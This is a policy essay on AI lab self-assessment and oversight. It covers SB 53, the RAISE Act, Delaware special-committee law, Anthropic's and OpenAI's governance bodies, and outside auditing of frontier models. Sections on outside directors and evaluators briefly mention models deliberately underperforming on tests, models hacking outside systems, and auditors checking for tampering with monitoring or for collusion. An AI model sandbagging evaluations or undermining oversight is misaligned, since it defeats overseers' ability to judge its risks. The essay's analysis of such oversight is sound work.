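American law takes roughly this approach to the sale of shares. A company has to tell investors about its risks, but federal officials don't decide whether the shares are a good buy. A drug company, by contrast, needs permission before it can sell a new drug. California and New York have chosen disclosure for AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, check whether a model has crossed them, and use third parties in the assessment. The act lets each company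 choose its own thresholds.

A large developer must also publish a report on or before the day it releases a new model. The developer must summarise in the report its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A laboratory that used no outside evaluators can disclose that and release the model.

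The company may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. It sends summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public doesn't see them. European law relies more on confidential reporting. Under the EU AI Act, companies make disclosures similar to California's directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

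An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted text has no such requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty. In the earlier hypothetical, a positive finding cost the laboratory $200 million, so a $1 million penalty would be half a percent of what the laboratory saved by avoiding that finding. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, and SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety,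 cites unfair-competition and nuisance law in its caption.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. A laboratory that sincerely trusted a weak test would have a fair defence. Companies also have a reason to write their frameworks loosely, because they can be penalised for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a breach.

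Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act closely follows California's law. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and, as Davis Polk notes, follow them. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), all developers of models above the computing threshold will have to publish transparency reports.

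New York will also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a death that results from losing control of a model. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

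New York may turn out to be the stricter state in practice. Its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

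### Employees who know the test was weak

Staff may know that a test was inadequate long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

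If the company retaliates and the employee sues, he has to show that his report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated him the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

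These are serious protections, but they may not cover an employee who thinks his team should have spent another month on elicitation, because he may not be able to point to a broken rule or a specific danger. The section also doesn't protect him if he goes to a journalist. The late amendments removed protection for contractors, so a laboratory's testers working on contract may have to rely on other laws.

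### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

No federal statute has displaced either act as of early December 2026, though SB 53 gives way to the extent that federal law overrides it. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)), but the order does not itself repeal those laws.

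Drafts in both houses of Congress would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the House draft, from June. The Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That would replace disclosure with something much closer to approval. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard could follow.

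### How far reputation can restrain a laboratory

Because the penalties are so small, disclosure has to work mainly through reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

Anthropic recently showed restraint. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

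The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its decision doesn't bind its competitors.

The delay is decent evidence that a laboratory will voluntarily accept a visible setback. It is harder to tell how much reputation influenced the decision. Amodei may simply have thought the delay was right. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, so looking careful may have helped it commercially.

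Outsiders can see and praise a delay. But if a laboratory tests half-heartedly and reports that its model is safe, they may not notice, and its reputation doesn't suffer.

### A weak test, honestly reported

Suppose a model completes a crucial step in making a weapon on 3% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. A team that lets it try once will probably see it fail, while a team that lets it try 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The first team can truthfully report that the model failed. SB 53 requires a summary but doesn't specifically require the team to disclose the number of attempts. Readers can't repeat the test because they don't have the secret tasks or the version of the model that doesn't refuse.

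Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to letting the laboratory decide alone. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. They welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their own products' safety.

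Defenders can reply that this criticism was possible because Google published the warning. Disclosure can work if a few experts ask why the model got only one attempt and competitors can say that they allowed 100, even if not every reader can repeat the test. Once a model is public, users may also demonstrate an ability that the laboratory said the model lacked. Investigators could then compare the published report with the full version that SB 53 requires the company to keep.

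The reply is a good argument for publishing more about elicitation, including the attempts made, the tools used and the time spent. But users can expose a mistaken finding only after release, when an attacker may already have discovered the ability it missed, and they can never test a model that stays inside the laboratory.

A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gives some idea of how much readers can learn from the frameworks. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They explained each of the 780 scores and quoted the framework in support. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

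The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion, was 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low totals are partly a result of the benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also scored whether a commitment was in writing, which doesn't show whether it was good or the company kept it. Companies have since revised several of the frameworks.

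The peer ceiling is more damaging, because immature science can't explain why a company lacks a commitment that a competitor has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so a reader with the full test results still couldn't tell whether the finding followed the policy.

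### The business judgment rule without the usual board

Self-assessment resembles the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to an informed board's decision. SB 53 goes further by requiring the company to publish a summary of its assessments. But it too leaves the decision to the company and focuses on whether the company followed its own procedure and described it honestly.

The rule assumes that decision makers are informed and honest and have no disqualifying stake. Laboratories have a strong claim to be informed, and there is no need to assume bad faith. But executives who own shares in a laboratory have a reason to want its tests to find no dangerous capabilities.

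The rule also has a board in mind, whereas at Anthropic two officers ordinarily make the decision.

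## The case for independent directors or trustees

A laboratory can keep its tests in-house without letting people who profit from a negative finding make that finding. Its staff would still run the tests and draw out the model's abilities, but a committee of outside directors or a body of trustees would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous capabilities. None of them would own shares in the company or have a launch date to meet.

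A committee of independent directors keeps the secrecy and quick access of self-assessment, and it can tell the staff to test for another month. An outside evaluator who gets an alarming result can publish it but can't stop the release, as a board can. American companies listed on a stock exchange already use a similar arrangement for their accounts, with independent directors rather than the chief executive hiring the auditor.

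The obvious worry is that the committee would be independent only on paper. Delaware's judges have spent decades working out how to tell.

### What makes a committee real

Grupo México owned about 54% of Southern Peru, a copper producer listed in New York, and nearly all of Minera México, a private mining company. In 2004 it proposed selling Minera to Southern Peru for about $3 billion in Southern Peru shares. Southern Peru's board formed a special committee of experienced businessmen, who hired Goldman Sachs and a leading law firm. But the board asked the committee only to evaluate the deal, and did not expressly give it the power to negotiate or look for alternatives.

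Goldman's early work valued Minera far below the asking price. The committee could have walked away, but it and its bankers switched to a comparison of the two companies that valued Southern Peru's own shares below their market price, which made the asking price look fair. In *In re Southern Peru* (2011), Chancellor Leo Strine of the Court of Chancery blamed the committee's "controlled mindset". He awarded about $1.3 billion in damages, or roughly $2 billion with interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award the next year.

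The members were capable and had excellent advisers. They failed because they thought Grupo México's deal was the only one available, so they looked for a reading of the numbers that supported it. A safety committee that can only comment on a laboratory's report is in much the same position.

Good advisers help a committee only if they are loyal to it. In *Kahn v. Tremont* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to shift the burden of proof based on the approval of a committee whose lawyer and banker both had earlier links to the controlling shareholder's companies. Two of the committee's three members had left most of the work to the chairman, a former paid consultant to one of those companies.

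A committee can also do nearly everything right and still be deceived. David Murdock owned about 40% of Dole Food and bought the rest in 2013 for $13.50 a share. In *In re Dole Food* (2015), the Court of Chancery found that the committee negotiating with him had been diligent, but that Dole's president had given it false, low forecasts and then given better ones to Murdock's lenders. The court held Murdock and the president liable for about $148 million.

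Personal ties are the hardest thing to test. In *In re Oracle* (2003), shareholders accused four Oracle directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares when they knew bad results were coming. The board gave two new directors, both Stanford professors, the power to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Neither had sold any shares. They interviewed 70 witnesses, wrote a report of more than a thousand pages and recommended dropping the case.

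Strine, then a vice chancellor, rejected the recommendation. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the two committee members. Another was a Stanford graduate and a generous donor, and Ellison had given the university money and discussed giving much more. Although nobody showed that the professors had been bought, the committee had to prove its own independence. Strine doubted that anyone could comfortably accuse a colleague and two of the university's benefactors of fraud.

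In 2004 the same court dismissed the claims after looking at the evidence, so the professors may well have been right. But independence is meant to let outsiders rely on a conclusion without redoing the work, and they can't rely on a compromised committee even when its answer is correct. This matters a great deal for a finding that an AI system has no dangerous capabilities, because few outsiders can redo the work. Section 144 has since made such ties harder to challenge in court.

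### How deals turn out when committees decide

Some evidence suggests that minority shareholders get more money when independent directors can veto a buyout. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the minority can propose a merger, which a committee of independent directors can block, or can offer to buy the shares directly from their owners, in which case the committee can only make a recommendation. Guhan Subramanian's *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007) found that minority shareholders did worse in the direct offers. Courts also reviewed those offers less strictly in the years he studied, so the veto can't explain the whole difference.

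Thomas Bates, Michael Lemmon and James Linck (2006), in *Shareholder Wealth Effects and Bid Negotiation in Freeze-Out Deals*, examined controlling shareholders' proposals to buy out minority shareholders between 1988 and 2003. On average, minority shareholders received more than their proportional share of the gains. When those negotiating for the minority rejected a first offer, the controlling shareholder often raised it or gave up. These results are encouraging, though the study doesn't show how the same deals would have gone without a committee of independent directors.

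The benefits of extra procedure are less obvious. After *M&F Worldwide* rewarded controllers for using both a committee and a shareholder vote, more of them used both. Fernán Restrepo's *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (2021) found no clear change in what minority shareholders were paid.

These studies measure prices, so they don't apply directly to negative findings, which have no price. The closest comparison is with committees like Oracle's, which decide whether their own colleagues did something wrong. Minor Myers (2009), in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, found that they pursued or settled claims in about 40% of cases, although lawyers had widely assumed that they nearly always recommended dismissal. This suggests that directors can deliver bad news about their colleagues. It is unknown whether they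 were right to clear them in the other 60% of cases.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body designed to be independent. Its five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and its arrangements are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Most trusts benefit particular people, but Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this one is a "purpose trust", which the trustees must manage to further a purpose that mirrors the company's own.

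The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, which it can do through a special share. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders would get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The founders' votes help choose the remaining directors, but not those the trust elects.

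Trust-appointed directors can lose their board majority when a seat is vacant. Anthropic announced in April that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given the trust's appointees a majority. But *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could presumably have restored its majority by filling the seat.

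The trustees also depend on the company in some ways. They choose their own successors, but Anthropic says they consult the company when they do. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check the terms on which shareholders could change or dissolve the trust. *Loops* presumes that a large majority of shareholders could do so.

None of this gives the trustees a say in ordinary findings, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy.

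The exception, in section 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, is a report that relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. If the two officers conclude that a model is dangerous but that stopping would achieve little because competitors' models are just as dangerous, they need approval from both the board and the trust. If they conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, they can sign the report themselves. The independent bodies therefore have a veto when the officers admit to a danger and excuse it, but not when the officers find no danger.

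Section 3.6, on outside review, has a similar gap. Anthropic must obtain a review only if it has concluded that a model in the report crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Either officer, the board or the trust can declare that the second condition is met. But the first depends on the company's own finding, so if the company wrongly concludes that no model crosses the threshold, no review is required. Findings about chemical or biological weapons never trigger the requirement.

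Soon after Anthropic introduced these narrow conditions in February 2026, Williams and Freund criticised them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing that the company would in effect be grading its own homework. On 29 April, according to Anthropic's update log (2026), the trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. This is a large improvement, because the trustees can now have someone examine a negative finding on any threshold in a Risk Report, whether or not the officers think it necessary.

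The reviewers would get good access, because Anthropic may withhold only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the trust can also ask for a private review, which would inform only the trustees.

The reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, which the policy defines as a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home. Reviewers with ties like those of Oracle's Stanford professors would pass that test. Anthropic also looks for people with reasons to be candid and rules out teams that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies, so the trust could reject them on other grounds.

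Timing is a bigger weakness. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, and it sends each report to the outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. By then the officers have made their decision. If a model goes on sale just after one report, the next may be six months away, and the reviewers then have another month. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the trust's power applies to Risk Reports. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later.

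Williams and Freund suggest the simpler change of requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would cost relatively little. It would also let the board make decisions that it now only hears about, though it would work best if the founders on the board did not vote.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more power over a release. OpenAI said that the committee could delay one until it was satisfied about safety. When the board set up the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. He left that September, and the committee then consisted of four outside directors. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had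 run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The committee's powers became harder to take away in October 2025. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, were examining its plan to make its business a public benefit corporation. They agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint and could remove the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee would remain a committee of the foundation. The committee can overrule a finding of no dangerous capability, because it can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it.

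The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the same information as the directors. The committee's other members may serve on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, so a public official would at least learn of an attempt to weaken the committee.

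Another condition, in the October 2025 terms, requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Without this rule, even a director who owns no shares would use the laboratory's 20% cut-off from the earlier example, rather than the public's 2%, if he saw his job as protecting the company. Directors who follow the rule should end up much closer to 2%.

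The foundation has its own financial interest. It received about 26% of the company in the restructuring, so its ability to fund good causes rises and falls with OpenAI's value. Committee members gain nothing personally, and they would not normally count as interested under Delaware law. But a director who wants the foundation to fund medical research still has a reason to hope that the next model is safe to sell.

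OpenAI's committee also differs from a special committee in what happens when it does nothing. A buyout that depends on a special committee's approval fails if the committee stays silent. At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes the finding and the release goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, so a busy or hesitant committee lets the model out.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have now promised to set up something similar. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord came after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems.

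The accord sets out four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including their abilities in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical threats, and makes sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. The fourth layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors", which receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

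The companies set no deadlines in September, but agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about directors is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

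Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026), as did Dario Amodei (Basu). There is already one route to enforcement, because a company that writes these promises into the safety framework California requires it to publish has a legal duty to keep them.

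The accord also doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026) criticizes this omission in *Schellman CEO* and adds that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could comply with either a thorough assessment or a superficial one. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but anyone can check this criticism against the accord's text.

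The same vagueness affects the board committees. A company could borrow a stock exchange's definition of an independent director, which would miss ties like those in *Oracle*. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the members of an independent committee would owe their seats to the man whose decisions they review. In *Lynch*, the court denied committees full deference partly because of this sort of pressure.

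Even a committee that passed every test in *Oracle* would have a limited mandate, about as narrow as that of Southern Peru's committee. Its job under the accord is to oversee controls and make sure the company fixes problems. Nobody has to ask it whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nothing in the four layers expressly lets it refuse a release.

### Would outside directors do any better?

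Directors need to know enough about the tests to ask what the staff didn't try, and to recognise a poor answer. The most common objection is that they don't understand the tests, and few could tell whether 100 attempts at a task were enough or whether a model had underperformed on purpose. But directors regularly make decisions about work they could not do themselves. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines without running the trials himself, and Kolter is a specialist in the subject.

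An independent director or trustee also needs an adviser, and finding one is a more serious difficulty. A committee valuing a copper mine can choose among many banks, and a court can examine the bank's figures later. Far fewer people can elicit the full abilities of a frontier model, and many of them work for the laboratories. Anthropic itself says that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its Risk Reports.

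Conflicts of interest from share ownership are easier to deal with. Listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in stock so that they think like shareholders, which is the wrong incentive for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a concurrent private sale. An alarming finding could move the share price within minutes. A laboratory could pay the members of its safety committee in cash and forbid them to own its stock, as Anthropic already does with its trustees. Members with no stake may work less hard, but a good salary and a public reputation can partly replace the incentive that shares provide.

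Legal power is also weaker than it looks if everyone else in the company opposes its use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. A committee thinking of halting a popular product will remember this, even though the dispute was not about a capability finding and the board had explained itself badly. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that only trustees or a charity can remove committee members, but employees could still resign.

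The information directors receive may matter most. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee can act on such warnings only if someone passes them on. Otherwise, like Dole's directors, it may decide honestly but rely on bad numbers.

Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice an omission, and gives the board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. A committee could go further by questioning the testers without their managers present and asking to see the runs that the final report left out. It could also pay someone else to test the model again, with enough access and time to try what the laboratory's staff had not.

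## The case for outside evaluators

A committee could hire an existing organisation to retest a model. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio are small organisations that test other companies' models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and laboratories give some of them access before release. They understand the tests, which most directors don't, and they have no model of their own to launch. Their supporters want them to see much more and their conclusions to carry more weight.

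*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outside evaluators. It proposes that outside experts with "deep, secure access to non-public information" check a laboratory's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with published standards. The public can't judge much of what matters, because laboratories have good reasons to keep some of it secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret. The laboratory's own staff can judge it, but they are under pressure to sign off before the launch. Governments have trouble hiring enough specialists. That leaves private experts, who can review the confidential information and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

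The auditor would examine the whole company, not just one model. A laboratory usually has many versions of a model, and a thorough test of the public one reveals little about a less restricted version that only staff can use. The laboratory may also give a model a new tool a week after the test. A model that couldn't carry out a cyberattack may be able to once it can run its own code, but the old negative finding would still be on file. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's conclusions lapse when the model or its set-up changes materially.

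Several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from the idea too. But they say bluntly that a cheap audit proves little.

### What a reader can conclude from an audit

The value of an audit depends heavily on how much access evaluators have to the model. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can see part of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can see the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and can train it further. Some researchers count reading the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box.

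They define four AI Assurance Levels, which combine this kind of access with time, documents and interviews. The cost estimates are their own and very rough.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box | In three weeks, auditors found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
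| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box, internal records, staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; white-box, power to examine anything | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
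| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At the limited level, auditors mostly take the laboratory's word for how it trained and tested the model. A clean report shows little more than that nobody found the dangerous ability in a few weeks with standard methods.

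At the moderate level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the laboratory's tests, look for signs that the model underperformed on purpose, read the records behind the release decision and check that customers get the model the auditors tested. These checks can expose a team that was careless or reported only its favourable results.

The two higher levels deal with a laboratory that lies. Very high assurance is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat. In January 2026 the paper suggested that high assurance might be feasible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

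They recommend limited assurance for all frontier developers and moderate assurance for the leading ones as a near-term goal. Moderate assurance suits the problem of negative findings fairly well, because the main worry there is optimism and weak testing, which honest people are prone to. It is also inexpensive compared with the $200 million that a positive finding cost the laboratory in the earlier example.

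### What outsiders do today

An outside evaluator could do three different jobs. It could rerun the laboratory's own tests, which would catch a scoring error or a fluke. It could run its own tests, which would add evidence and might also show that the laboratory had been testing for the wrong thing. Or it could decide whether the model has a dangerous capability, which is the only job that takes the decision away from people who gain from finding none.

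The industry's own account of current practice, from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outsiders confirming results, applying different methods and lending specialist skills, but not making findings. It says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own processes. Even rerunning tests is usually limited to results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It also requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often can't get.

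METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 went further than most outside evaluations. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

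Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR measured something narrower, but its estimate is close enough to the threshold that whether the models have crossed it depends heavily on who interprets the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's ability to say so publicly is very valuable, but under Anthropic's policy the company's two officers still decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

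On 16 November, OpenAI announced a broader but shallower arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are placing staff inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it would not directly check a capability finding like the one on Astra.

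In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit, since nobody forced it to let them in.

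Even Brundage and colleagues would leave the finding to the laboratory and have the auditor publish an opinion on it, for instance that the auditor agrees the risk is currently low. A law or the laboratory's own policy could give that opinion more force by barring the laboratory from releasing a model it had found to have no dangerous capabilities unless the auditor agreed. Neither METR nor OpenAI's four assessors would meet the standard of Delaware's courts, which gave weight to a committee only if it could say no.

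### How the terms shape an honest result

Laboratories and evaluators usually negotiate each engagement separately and keep the contract confidential. The laboratory chooses the evaluator and has a large say in what is tested. If a model is poor at biology and good at hacking, a laboratory that invites biologists to test it will get an accurate, reassuring report that leaves out the hacking. The laboratory can also return to the evaluator whose methods have raised the fewest alarms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by assessors the companies select. This overlooks independent tests of public models, but those come after release.

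Short testing windows favour a negative result. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can hardly build a new one for an ability that surprises them. A fault in the connection to the model may take hours to show up. Laboratories have also updated models partway through an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless.

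Access also depends largely on goodwill. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice, and elsewhere laboratories can mostly decide how much access to give. An evaluator who embarrasses a laboratory may not see its next model, and that risk can soften findings even if nobody makes a threat. For example, two colleagues who disagree over whether a result is "alarming" or "notable" might settle on "notable" because they want access to the model due in spring.

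Outside evaluators may also be limited in what they can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI to explain the limits of its work. Readers therefore know what kind of gap there is in the evidence, but they still can't check the conclusions themselves.

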